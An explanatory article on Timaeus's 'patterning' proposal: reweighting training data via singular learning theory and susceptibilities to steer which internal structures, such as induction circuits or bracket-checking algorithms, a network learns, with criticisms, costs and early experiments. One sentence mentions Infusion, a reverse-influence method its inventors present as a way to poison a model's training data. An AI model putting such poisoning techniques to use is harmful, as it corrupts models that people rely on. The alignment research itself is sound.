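# Patterning: Timaeus's proposal to shape what models learn through their training data

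## What patterning proposes and the theory behind it

Patterning is a proposed method of training neural networks in which the user decides what a network should learn, then calculates which training data will make it learn that. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe it as the "dual" of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. An interpretability researcher starts with a trained network and tries to find out what it has learned, and therefore how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Someone doing patterning starts with the behavior they want and looks for training data that will produce it.

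A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The training data are the examples it learns from. The loss measures how badly the network does on those examples, and training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a procedure called gradient descent. Generalization is how the trained network behaves on inputs that were not in the training data. During training, the weights come to carry out particular computations. For instance, an attention head, the part of a language model that pulls in information from earlier in the text, may specialize in repeated phrases. "Internal structure" refers to all such computations, from the job of a single head to a whole algorithm.

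### From training data to behavior

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Wang and Murfet co-wrote, gave reasons for wanting a method like patterning before patterning was proposed. It starts from how developers do alignment, which it defines as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. Most of the standard techniques work through the choice of training data. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, or have a model judge answers against a written constitution. In each case the developer changes what the network trains on and gradient descent adjusts the weights, so no one writes a value into them directly.

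The evidence is stronger for the claim that data shapes internal structure. Small language models first learn which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and only later how to continue a phrase from earlier in the text or match nested brackets. There is less evidence for the further claim that internal structure determines behavior on new inputs. Researchers have traced some behaviors to particular circuits, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the general claim as their position and acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out the mathematics of the connection.

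If both claims hold, tests may not reveal which solution a network has learned. A large network usually has many weight settings that fit its training data equally well, and some of them solve the task in different ways. Wang and Murfet give the example of a network trained to tell whether a string of brackets is properly nested, using a training set in which every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets happens to be properly nested. A network that checks the nesting and one that only counts brackets will both score perfectly on the training set and on any test drawn from the same source, but they will give different answers for ")(". A tester can add that string to the bracket test, but nobody can list in advance all the inputs that matter for a general-purpose model. The position paper therefore concludes that developers need to know which solution formed and which data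 would have produced a different one.

AI training has come far without a theory, so one may doubt that it needs one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond by comparing it to the steam engine, which was built by tinkering but came to need thermodynamics when higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents. The comparison supports having some theory of training, though not this one in particular. They also call it "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding safety requires is out of reach. Finally, they raise a difficulty that bears directly on patterning. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions generate part of its training data, so the person choosing the data controls only some of it.

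### Why two solutions with equal loss are not equally likely

These researchers use singular learning theory (SLT) to predict which of several good solutions a network will learn. SLT, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, is a theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behavior.

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the weights. It keeps a probability distribution over all of them, the posterior, and updates it as data comes in. After n examples the posterior probability of a weight setting w is

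p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n·L(w)),

where L(w) is the average loss at w and φ(w) is the prior, the probability assigned to w before any data. The probability of a whole solution is the sum over all the settings in its neighborhood. A neighborhood can therefore gain probability in two ways, by having a low loss at its center or by containing a great many settings that do nearly as well as the center.

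The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how plentiful those nearly-as-good settings are. The settings near the solution whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than some small tolerance fill a certain volume. Halving the tolerance shrinks that volume by a factor that approaches 2 to the power λ as the tolerance goes to zero. If a network had just two weights and its loss were w₁² + w₂², the good settings would form a disc whose area is proportional to the tolerance. Halving the tolerance would halve the area, so λ would be 1. If the loss were w₁² alone, the second weight could take any value without changing the loss. The good settings would then form a strip whose width shrinks only by a factor of the square root of 2, so λ would be ½. A low LLC means that many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. In a classical statistical model with d parameters, λ is always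 d/2, but in a neural network it can be far lower.

Watanabe's central result joins loss and LLC in one quantity, the free energy F of a neighborhood, which is minus the logarithm of the neighborhood's unnormalized posterior probability. With lower-order terms dropped,

F = nL + λ log n.

The neighborhood with the lower F gets more of the posterior, and the odds of solution A against solution B are exp(F_B − F_A). Suppose both have the same loss, A has an LLC of 10, B has an LLC of 12, and n is 10,000. The loss terms cancel, leaving exp(2 log n) = n², or odds of 100 million to one in favor of A. The dropped terms would change that figure but, at large n, not which solution is favored. Among solutions with equal loss, the posterior therefore concentrates on the one with the lowest LLC.

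A simple solution can win even when it fits the data worse. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about what this means for alignment. If A's loss were 0.001 higher than B's and everything else stayed the same, the posterior at n = 10,000 would still favor A by about 4,500 to one. B's better fit would outweigh its complexity only past roughly 20,000 examples. If B is the behavior the developers intended, with all its exceptions and edge cases, and A is a shortcut that complies on most of the training inputs, then data that specifies B perfectly may still produce A.

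Patterning uses the same arithmetic. The LLC depends on the data as well as the network, because the data determines which changes to the weights raise the loss. If a developer can find examples that reduce how much disturbance B tolerates without affecting A's tolerance, adding them raises B's LLC and leaves A's unchanged. A rise from 12 to 13 would multiply the odds against B by another 10,000. Data that raises one solution's LLC therefore favors the other, even if both solutions classify every added example correctly. Wang and Murfet use this method to choose between the two bracket algorithms.

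This would be of little use for steering internal structure if the posterior depended only on a network's outputs and not on how the network computes them. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) proposes that it depends on both, a hypothesis called structural Bayesianism. The intuition is that a network's algorithm determines how its weights can change without affecting its outputs. Some weights do nothing, others matter only in combination, and a change in one place may cancel a change in another. Two networks that compute identical outputs in different ways should therefore differ in which changes leave those outputs the same.

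Murfet and Troiani work this out for Turing machines, which are idealized computers. They let the simulating machine misread entries of a program's code with some probability, which turns the discrete set of programs into a continuous space with a loss defined on it. For each entry of the code, they count the misreadings that flip the program's answer on a given input. These counts determine the curvature of the loss around the program. The loss rises in all directions if each entry affects the answer independently, but has flat directions if the effects overlap. It is especially flat around a program that corrects its own errors while running, which puts an upper limit on that program's LLC. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different posterior probabilities. This is a mathematical result about small, noisy Turing machines. The support for the broader reading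 consists of worked examples, three of them in Murfet and Troiani's paper, because no general definition of a program's "internal structure" exists to check the result against. For neural networks, structural Bayesianism remains a hypothesis, and Wang and Murfet present it as one.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

Large networks are trained by gradient descent, not by computing a posterior. Gradient descent starts from one random setting and follows the slope of the loss, estimated on a small batch of examples at a time (hence "stochastic" gradient descent, or SGD). It might well stop somewhere the posterior considers improbable. Wang and Murfet acknowledge in a footnote that the correspondence "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

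They cite a 2021 study by Mingard and colleagues, which compared how often SGD arrives at a given function with the probability that Bayesian inference assigns to the same function. The study found that the two agree closely, with smaller differences that depend on training settings such as batch size and learning rate. This is encouraging, but the agreement is about functions, meaning the models' outputs, so it does not by itself show that SGD responds to the LLC when somebody changes the data.

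An experiment by Carroll and colleagues comes closer. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to infer a linear rule from a few examples and apply it. The networks could learn a general solution that works for any such rule, or one that memorizes the rules in the training set and has a lower loss but a higher LLC. Timaeus (2025), the research group where Murfet and Wang worked, reports that the networks memorized when trained on few rules, generalized when trained on many, and in between first approached the general solution and then left it for the memorizing one. This resembles the crossover in the worked example, with training steps in place of n, but only by analogy. The formula needs a value for n, and no one has shown which n corresponds to a given stage of gradient descent, so odds such as 100 million to one are a poor guide to how often training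 will end at A. Networks trained on the same bracket data from different random starts end up with different algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with very lopsided odds.

Newer theoretical support comes from *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026), which models the late phase of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that, under reasonable settings, if SGD settles locally on a distribution, that distribution is effectively a tempered posterior (one in which the loss counts for more or less than in the ordinary formula), corrected for regions that SGD cannot easily reach. The result is for plain SGD, whereas developers mostly train language models with more elaborate variants. It is also local, so it helps with measurements around a network that has finished training, but less with predicting which of two distant solutions training will find.

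The best-known criticism of SLT itself comes from Skalse (2023), who argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize well. A network with more weights than training examples can express many functions that fit the data, and most of them would do badly on new data, yet training tends to find a good one. Skalse constructed a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials, with the parameters arranged so that a more complicated polynomial has a lower LLC than a simpler one. SLT fully applies to this model, but the model would generalize badly. So a low LLC does not in itself mean that a function is simple in any ordinary sense. That depends on how weights map to functions, and Skalse thinks the explanation for generalization has to come from that map.

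Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the LLC already takes the map into account, since its value depends on the map, the prior and the data together. He also said that SLT does give the expected generalization error of a Bayesian learner, which is about λ/n for large n. Murfet and other SLT researchers also replied under the post. They thought SLT comes close to explaining how models with so many parameters can generalize at all, but agreed that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. One of them wrote that SLT is "not yet a theory of deep learning" and saw its promise in explaining how structure emerges during training. Both sides accepted that the polynomial example was artificial, and that in real networks a low LLC probably does go with simplicity.

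Patterning holds up fairly well in this exchange because it requires the LLC to be measurable, to change when the data changes, and to have some influence on where training ends up, but does not require the favored solution to be simple in a sense people would recognize. Skalse's argument does mean that researchers have to check whether the solution with the low LLC is the sensible one, rather than assume it.

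Vaintrob (2025) questions the formula for F in *SLT Is a Thermodynamic Theory of Bayesian Learning*. The formula is exact in the limit where n goes to infinity and the number of weights stays fixed. But real networks have many weights, and in the worst case the formula might become accurate only when the number of examples is exponential in the number of weights. The formula also requires the flat directions in the loss to be exactly flat, and any small imperfection makes them not quite flat. Vaintrob gives the example of approximating a matrix by a product of two smaller ones, where the exact Bayesian answer is known. For matrices resembling those in trained networks, even the rate at which free energy grows with n is wrong in the SLT approximation.

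Yet Vaintrob praises Timaeus's experiments, including those on susceptibilities, which measure how a network's posterior responds to changes in its data. Patterning relies on these measurements, which in Vaintrob's view are ordinary statistical physics and hold whether or not the SLT limit applies. If that is right, the measurements don't depend on the formula for F, and the criticism applies only when patterning uses a difference in LLC to predict which of two algorithms a network will learn. Those predictions do depend on the formula, so they need support from experiments.

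### From Timaeus to Resolution

The research program began with Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Timaeus started in October 2023 to pursue it, with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and around $2.5 million for the year. Its early work was on estimating LLCs, first in toy models and then in models with billions of parameters.

The name "patterning" was in print by February 2025, when Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues listed "Interpretability (learning to read)" and "Patterning (learning to write)" as two directions for future work. They described patterning as a future science of engineering the patterns in training data, but offered no procedure for it. *Programs as Singularities* followed in April 2025. That same year, Baker and colleagues published the work on susceptibilities that Wang and Murfet later inverted. Their January 2026 paper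 supplied the equation and the first experiments under that name.

Later in 2026, the researchers at Timaeus formed a nonprofit called Resolution, first launched as Sequent, with the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research, and Murfet and Jesse Hoogland are among the founders. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and hoped to raise $100–150 million at the start. SLT is one of several approaches Resolution is pursuing, and the founders do not expect it to be enough alone. They write that it might give them "the knobs" (when to intervene in training to best influence a model) "but not the settings for those knobs" (what the model's behavior should be). They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI systems as they grow more capable than the people overseeing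 them.

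## How a desired change becomes a set of training weights

In patterning, the user first trains a model in the ordinary way and estimates how the trained model would respond if each training example counted slightly more. The user then calculates from those estimates how much each example should count, and trains a new model with the examples weighted accordingly. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) turned Wang and Murfet's equation into a procedure that gives every training example its own weight, and tried it on a model with 9 billion parameters.

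### Choosing what to measure

The user starts with a trained model and decides which of its properties to change. Each property needs an observable, a quantity φ that the user can compute from the weights (φ no longer stands for the prior here). *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026), a primer on the theory, describes several kinds. The simplest is the model's loss on a single example. Another is the loss over the whole training distribution, whose average over the local posterior gives the LLC. For a single component, such as an attention head, the observable is the loss as that component's weights vary while all other weights stay frozen at their trained values. *Structural Inference* (2025), in which Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities, uses this component loss because its average is related to the component's share of the LLC. For the 9-billion-parameter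 model, Wang and colleagues chose losses on different parts of a benchmark.

Patterning tries to change the average of φ over the local posterior, rather than just its value at the trained weights. It uses the average partly because, if structural Bayesianism holds, the local posterior reflects how the model computes its answers. The average is also practical to use because it has a derivative with respect to the training data. This derivative, called the susceptibility, is the rate at which the average shifts as one example gains weight at the expense of all the others.

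The term comes from physics, where it can describe how strongly a material magnetizes in an external field. Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet to show how such responses can reveal internal structure. They took a 20-by-20 grid of spins, each tending to align with its neighbors, and built a wall between two of its three regions. Then they placed two probe spins in each region and calculated how strongly each probe varied together with the total magnetization of each region. The values were about 25 to 41 for a probe and its own region, and 0 or 1 for a probe and a region on opposite sides of the wall. These numbers alone would be enough to work out roughly where the wall was. In a neural network, training examples correspond to the probes and observables to the regions. The analogy explains why one might expect this to work, but nobody knows the internal structure of a large network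 in advance, so the answer can't be checked in the same way.

### Measuring a response without retraining

The obvious way to find a susceptibility is to give one example more weight, retrain, and see what changed. The 9-billion-parameter test had 74,508 training examples, so this would have taken 74,508 retrainings. A standard identity from statistical physics avoids them. If ℓ is the loss on the example and L is the average loss over the training data, then

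χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L],

where the covariance is over weight settings drawn from the local posterior of the original model. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together.

The identity holds because changing the data changes the posterior in a known way. Extra weight t on the example multiplies the probability of each weight setting by exp(−t(ℓ − L)), up to a constant, so probability shifts toward settings that do well on the example. Subtracting L accounts for the weight that the other examples give up. Suppose half the sampled settings have φ = 1 and ℓ − L = 0.2, and the other half have φ = 3 and ℓ − L = −0.2. The average of φ is 2 and the covariance is −0.2, so χ is 0.2. With t = 0.1, the second half becomes slightly more probable and the average of φ rises to about 2.02, an increase of tχ. If φ were unrelated to ℓ, its average would not change.

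Using the identity requires samples from the local posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces them by starting at the trained weights and taking gradient-descent steps, each with random noise and a pull back toward the start. The user sets the step size, the strength of the pull, and a temperature that controls how much extra loss the samples can have. Wang and Murfet used 300 draws from each of four runs for their small language model. For the bracket models they needed 5,000 draws per run, because larger steps made the sampling unstable. For the 9-billion-parameter model they used 100 draws from each of four runs, with 30 steps between draws.

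No theory determines which settings are right for a given network. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which applies the method to models of percolation and granular materials, describes a typical approach, which is to look for settings that give stable sampling at every saved stage of training and then inspect the loss during each run. This shows when a sampler has left the neighborhood, but would not show when it has stayed there and explored only part of it.

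The same draws can be reused for every training example, since the user only has to evaluate each example's loss at each draw. Component losses take more compute because each component needs its own sampling run with the rest of the network frozen. The results go into the susceptibility matrix χ, which has a row for each observable and a column for each training example.

### From a target to training weights

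The user now writes down the target dμ, the list of changes wanted in the observables. Its signs and proportions are what matter, because a separate number α sets the overall strength. The weights then follow from

s = χ†dμ and ρ = 1 + αs.

The vector s has one entry per example. Retraining multiplies each example's loss by its ρ, so an example with ρ = 1 counts as much as before. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many reweightings would produce the same predicted change. The pseudo-inverse of χ, written χ†, picks the one whose entries have the lowest sum of squares. The predicted change is a first-order estimate, which treats each observable as responding in strict proportion to the change in training weights.

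An invented case with two observables and three training examples shows the calculation. The target, dμ = (2, −6), is to raise the first observable by 2 and lower the second by 6.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ, first observable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| χ, second observable | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| s | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| ρ with α = 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ρ with α = 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

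The two rows of χ are at right angles (the products of their matching entries sum to zero), so we can handle each part of the target separately. The first row has a sum of squares of 2 and a target of 2, so it contributes 2/2 times itself, or (1, 0, −1). The second has a sum of squares of 6 and a target of −6, so it contributes −1 times itself, or (−1, 2, −1). Adding them gives s = (0, 2, −2). Multiplying χ by s confirms that the first observable changes by (−1)(−2) = 2 and the second by (−2)(2) + (1)(−2) = −6.

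More weight on example 2 lowers the second observable without changing the first. Less weight on example 3 raises the first and lowers the second. More weight on example 1 raises both, which helps with one half of the target and hurts the other, and here the two effects cancel. Adding 1 to every entry gives another solution, (1, 3, −1), with the same predicted change, but its squares sum to 11 instead of 8.

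With α = 0.25, retraining would aim for a quarter of the target, up to a constant that depends on the sampler's temperature. With α = 0.75, example 3 gets a weight of −0.5, which has no obvious meaning in training. Taken literally, it would train the model to do worse on that example, and the loss on an example can usually grow without limit. The user can keep α below 0.5 in this case or handle negative weights another way, as Wang and colleagues did by swapping the labels on such examples.

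Retraining minimizes the reweighted loss, divided by the total weight to keep its overall scale the same. In theory the weights average exactly 1, because each row of χ sums to zero. In the main 9-billion-parameter run they averaged 0.966, because the sampler estimates losses from small batches. The user then measures the observables again on the new model, since χ describes only the first model. Any further correction requires measuring a new χ.

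### Weak couplings and impossible targets

Suppose the first row of χ were ten times smaller, (0.1, 0, −0.1), with everything else as before. Reweighting the data now has little effect on the first observable, so raising it by 2 takes a contribution of (10, 0, −10) instead of (1, 0, −1). The solution becomes s = (9, 2, −11), and even α = 0.25 gives weights of 3.25, 1.5 and −1.75.

A weak row also magnifies measurement errors. If sampling noise made the entries of the original row 1.05 and −1.05, the first contribution would fall only from 1 to 0.95. The same error of 0.05 in the weak row would reduce the contribution from 10 to 6.7, and an equal error in the opposite direction would raise it to 20. So the calculated weights are least reliable for the targets that require the most drastic reweighting.

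In general the rows are not at right angles, so Wang and Murfet first break χ into modes. Each mode pairs one pattern in the data with one combination of observables and has a strength σ. Reweighting along the data pattern changes only that combination. Inverting χ means dividing by σ for each mode. If the target is a single mode, the answer is that mode's data pattern. Wang and Murfet used this to choose the tokens to reweight in their induction experiment.

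Some targets are impossible to reach. If two observables respond identically to every training example, no reweighting can move one without the other. For example, if both rows of χ are (1, 0, −1) and the target is still (2, −6), the pseudo-inverse gives the closest achievable change, (−2, −2). The first observable then falls by 2, although the user asked for it to rise by 2. Multiplying χ by s before retraining is therefore a useful check, since it gives the predicted change. Reweighting also cannot change a behavior that no training example affects, because χ has no column through which to change it.

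### What patterning adds to data attribution

Data attribution studies which training examples are responsible for a model's behavior. Its main tool, the influence function, is closely related to the susceptibility. A classical influence function estimates the effect of giving an example more weight by combining the slope of that example's loss, the slope of the quantity of interest and the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Elliott and Murfet show that when the loss has a single minimum and curves upward from it in every direction, the susceptibility equals the influence function to leading order, apart from a constant factor. A neural network's loss has flat directions, so its Hessian has no inverse, but the covariance used to calculate the susceptibility still exists.

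Kreer and colleagues made the same substitution in 2025 with the Bayesian influence function, which replaces the inverse Hessian with covariances estimated by SGLD. They reported state-of-the-art results in predicting the outcomes of retraining experiments. This is some of the better evidence that sampled covariances reflect real training, although Hoogland of Timaeus was among the researchers. It is also easier to predict the effect of given data than to choose data well.

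If the observable is the loss on one example, a row of χ is a Bayesian influence function up to scaling. Patterning adds the inversion, solving for all the weights at once to produce several desired changes together. In January, Wang and Murfet put more stress on another difference, that influence functions usually concern a model's predictions while patterning targets its internals. That difference had shrunk by September, when the observables were benchmark losses. Wang and colleagues accept that patterning can be read as influence-based data curation that uses the posterior instead of a single trained model. They also cite a 2026 method called Infusion, which runs influence functions in reverse to find small edits to training documents that will change a model's behavior. Its inventors present it as a way to attack a model by poisoning its data.

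One example's influence on another also changes during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that it rises and falls, and can even reverse sign when the model moves from one stage of learning to the next. This complicates a procedure that measures χ on a finished model and applies the resulting weights from the first step of the next run, because an example that would help the finished model might hold back an early one.

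Wang and Murfet therefore want to adjust the data during training, taking new measurements as structure appears. They compare this to embryos, where a small chemical signal at the right moment can decide what a cell becomes. They also expect it to save computation, because a brief adjustment during a critical period might be enough for training on the ordinary data to complete the change. As of January 2026, they had only made changes fixed before training began, and the 9-billion-parameter test in September also used fixed weights.

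### How reliable the calculation is

The formula for χ involves the true data distribution, which is unknown, so in practice χ is estimated from a finite training set. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, this estimate converges to the correct value as the dataset grows and the temperature rises at a suitable rate. The proof covers models with flat directions, where the older theory does not hold. It does not give the size of the error for any particular dataset, and it assumes exact samples from the posterior.

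SGLD samples are approximate. With a constant step size, they stay biased however long it runs, and the usual convergence guarantees rest on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks. Wang and colleagues list this among their limitations. Retraining checks the whole chain of approximations, since weights calculated from pure noise would not be expected to move the observables in the requested direction. But if the observables fail to move as predicted, that result alone will not show whether the error came from the sampler, the estimate or the linear approximation.

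The linear approximation fails when the change is large. In the earlier case with two groups of weight settings, where φ was 1 or 3, extra weight of t = 10 would raise the average of φ to 2.96. The straight-line prediction is 2 + 10 × 0.2 = 4, which correctly predicts an increase but is higher than the value of φ at any setting in the sample. Wang and colleagues therefore use the theory to choose the direction, s, and find α by trial. Their experiment went far beyond small changes, so its success is an empirical finding that the theory did not guarantee. The theory also doesn't ensure that the direction stays right, because a large enough change could lead training to a different solution, and χ at the first solution provides very little information about the new one.

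Wang and colleagues, citing Elliott and Murfet's primer, warn that even if the estimate of χ is good, its pseudo-inverse may be a poor estimate of the true one. If a mode's true strength is zero, the exact pseudo-inverse leaves it out, because no reweighting can move it. But sampling noise will give the mode a tiny estimated strength, and dividing by that tiny number produces enormous weights in a meaningless direction. More data reduces the noise, which makes the estimated strength smaller and the weights even larger.

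Ridge regularization fixes this by adding a small constant to the square of each mode's strength before dividing. In the weak row above, the sum of squares is 0.02, so adding a constant of 0.02 halves the row's contribution, from 10 to 5. The errors of ±0.05 that changed the contribution to 6.7 or 20 now change it to 4.6 or 4.0. However, the reweighting now aims for only half of the requested change in that observable, while the target for the strongly coupled one is almost unaffected. For any fixed constant, the regularized inverse computed from estimates does converge to the one computed from the true values as the estimates improve. Wang and colleagues used the plain pseudo-inverse and did not test whether regularization would change their results. With three observables and tens of thousands of examples, their risk may have been small, but it grows as users add observables that overlap.

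### What it costs

Most of the computation goes into evaluating the loss on every example at every draw. Wang and Murfet measure computation in forward passes, each of which is the model processing one example. They count a backward pass, which calculates gradients, as three forward passes. Training their small language model took about 15 million forward passes. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many, even though the measurements covered only about 4,000 steps' worth of data, which Wang and Murfet trained on repeatedly. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the measurement took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target then needs a full retraining.

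Wang and Murfet argue that measuring susceptibilities takes less compute relative to training as models grow. Training a larger model efficiently requires proportionally more data, so training compute rises with the square of model size. The compute needed to measure susceptibilities at one stage of training rises only in proportion to size. A model ten times larger would take 100 times as much compute to train and 10 times as much to measure, which would reduce a measurement-to-training ratio of 500 to 50.

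This assumes that the number of examples to measure stays the same. If every training example needs its own weight, the number of columns in χ grows with the dataset, so the compute needed for measurement also rises with the square of model size and the ratio stays at 500. The argument also assumes that the number of draws does not grow with the model and that the number of observables grows slowly. Adjusting the data during training would multiply the number of measurements, unless a few short interventions are enough.

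The argument does not apply to fine-tuning, where the dataset is often fixed. The test on a 9-billion-parameter model used 400 draws and evaluated 74,508 examples at each, or about 30 million evaluations, for a model that trained on each example once. By Wang and Murfet's way of counting, that takes on the order of 100 times the compute of the fine-tuning run, and the ratio would be about the same for a larger model trained on the same data.

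Wang and Murfet suggest training a less compute-intensive auxiliary model to predict susceptibilities, so that only a sample of the data needs direct measurement. Wang and colleagues also saved compute by reusing the training weights from the 9-billion-parameter model on a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family, with no new measurements. If small models can reliably stand in for large ones, the compute needed to measure the large model will no longer matter.

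## Tests on small transformers

Wang and Murfet note in their summary for the machine-learning conference ICML that the first evidence for patterning comes from two small networks. They tried to strengthen or suppress a known circuit in a language model, and to control which of two algorithms a second network would learn for sorting strings of brackets into valid and invalid.

### Strengthening and suppressing the induction circuit

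Suppose a text mentions "Mr Okafor" and "Mr" appears again a page later. A language model can predict that "Okafor" comes next, even if the name never occurred in its training data, because "Okafor" followed "Mr" last time. Transformers make this prediction with an induction circuit. In an early layer, a previous-token head stores at each position which token came just before, so the position of "Okafor" holds a record of "Mr". At the second "Mr", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "Okafor".

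Researchers had already located this circuit in the model Wang and Murfet used, which has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. The model's χ has 16 rows, one for each head's component loss, and a column for each token in its context. The first principal component accounts for about 96% of the variance among the columns and reflects responses that the heads largely share. The second principal component (PC2) accounts for only 2.2%, but *Structural Inference* found that it has repeated pairs of tokens at one end and word endings at the other. With the two layers analyzed separately, PC2 also separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in each of four models trained from different random starts.

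PC2 describes a balance between the induction circuit, which promotes the repeated token, and the other heads, which tend to suppress it. Wang and Murfet's target was a shift in this balance. Because this target is a single mode of χ, each token's PC2 score shows which way to change its weight.

Wang and Murfet based each token's weight on its score instead of using the score itself as the weight. Tokens scoring below −2, the strongest cases of repetition, got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment. Tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1. Between −2 and 0, the weight changed linearly with the score, so a score of −1 meant a weight of 2.5 in the 4x condition. The equation would also have moved the weights of word endings in the opposite direction, but this scheme did not include that change. They trained four models in each condition for up to about 20,000 steps, well past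 the point where the circuit normally forms.

The researchers detected induction heads with a standard score that measures how strongly a head attends to the correct earlier position when a random sequence repeats. With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and scored higher than in the baseline. Baseline models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three.

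PC2's share of the variance was 0.98% in the 0x model, compared with 2.96% in the baseline, which fits the loss of the circuit. But the share did not rise when the circuit strengthened. It was 2.88% at 2x and 2.16% at 4x, even though the 4x models had more induction heads than the baseline. Wang and Murfet call these values comparable to the baseline. Each value comes from a single model, so small differences may mean little.

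The intervention had side effects. In the 0x model, the heads' susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. In the 2x and 4x models, they stayed close to the baseline. All three reweighted models had a higher loss on ordinary text than the baseline, even though the 2x and 4x models had stronger induction heads. The 0x model had the highest loss, which is unsurprising because it never learned to use repetition. The 0x and 2x models began to fall behind the baseline at about the time the circuit normally forms, and the 4x model fell behind sooner.

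### Would a simpler rule have worked?

If a model gets no training signal from repeated phrases, it is hardly surprising that it fails to develop a circuit for repeating them. Anyone who knows what induction heads do could write a program to find repeated token pairs and change their weights, without measuring a single susceptibility. Wang and Murfet did not run this comparison, so their experiment cannot show whether χ chose better tokens than the program would have. (Wang and colleagues did include a simple alternative in the September test, a reweighting based only on length.)

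Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) come closest to supplying the missing control in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters and ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the same context, which removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss. Only one of the model's 128 heads scored above 80% on the test for induction heads, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. They also trained a model with the same number of tokens removed at random. After 5,000 steps, it could continue a repeated random sequence 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model trained without loss on repeated pairs. A simple rule is therefore enough to suppress most induction heads in a model more than 300 times the size of Wang and Murfet's.

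It is less clear that a plain rule would make induction heads form earlier. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied how many chunks of the training text contained repeated word pairs, using a model with two layers of eight heads. More repetition gave stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of chunks contained repetition. But the amount of repetition had no significant effect on when the heads appeared, whereas in Wang and Murfet's work they appeared sooner at 2x and 4x. This might be a point in favor of χ, or it might come from the difference between choosing texts and multiplying the loss on particular tokens. Only a direct comparison on the same model could separate the two explanations.

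The stronger argument for χ is that it might reveal structure nobody has thought to look for, and so nobody could write a plain rule for. The induction experiment doesn't test this, because researchers recognized PC2 by comparing it with a circuit they already knew.

### Fins on a map of susceptibilities

The same language model does provide one example of unexpected structure. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) listed the susceptibility of each token in its context for each of the 16 heads, then used UMAP to plot the tokens as points on a map. UMAP tries to keep points with similar lists close together. Biologists make such maps of cells from their gene activity, which is why the title refers to embryology. By the end of training, the points formed a long, thin body with different kinds of token in different regions. The body thickened between steps 9,000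 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed and repeated pairs separated from other tokens.

The map also showed a fin on the body, made up of spaces and newlines that followed other spaces. Tokens that came after longer runs of spaces tended to be farther out along the fin. This suggests that the model had learned to count spaces, though nobody has worked out how. UMAP can distort distances between far-apart points, so the shape of the body may not be reliable, but the fin also showed up in the average susceptibilities for spaces.

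Wang and Murfet then tried to remove the fin and to grow another. To remove it, they retrained the model on text with each run of spaces collapsed into a single space, and the fin's tokens spread out toward the tail. To grow another, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the training text, chosen at random, with runs of 1 to 50 of them, and a fin of brackets grew out of the head. They designed both edits by hand after studying the map, without inverting χ, and present them as sanity checks.

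Growing a fin is more impressive than removing one, but part of the new fin could come from the long runs of brackets in the edited text rather than from anything the new model had learned. Wang and Murfet drew the new model's map from the edited text and the original model's map from the original text. Mapping the original model on the edited text would separate the two possible causes.

### Choosing between two bracket algorithms

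The bracket experiment comes closer to the purpose of patterning, since its aim is to control how a network treats inputs unlike any in its training data. The networks must accept only properly nested strings of brackets. On the training data, they can do this either by checking the nesting (the Nested rule) or by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match (the Equal-Count rule). Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()(", but only Equal-Count accepts "())(".

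The training set leaves out all strings on which the rules disagree, and those strings form a held-out test. The correct answer is to reject these strings, so a network that follows Nested scores close to 1 and one that follows Equal-Count scores close to 0.

This setup comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on such strings. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test strings, but they differed on the held-out ones. Most followed one of the two rules, while a small third group accepted any held-out string that began with an opening bracket. One-layer networks never learned Nested, and two-layer networks learned it more readily than three-layer ones. Weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights toward zero, favored Nested in two-layer networks and Equal-Count in three-layer ones.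 The random start also affected which rule a network learned, so the data is only one of several influences.

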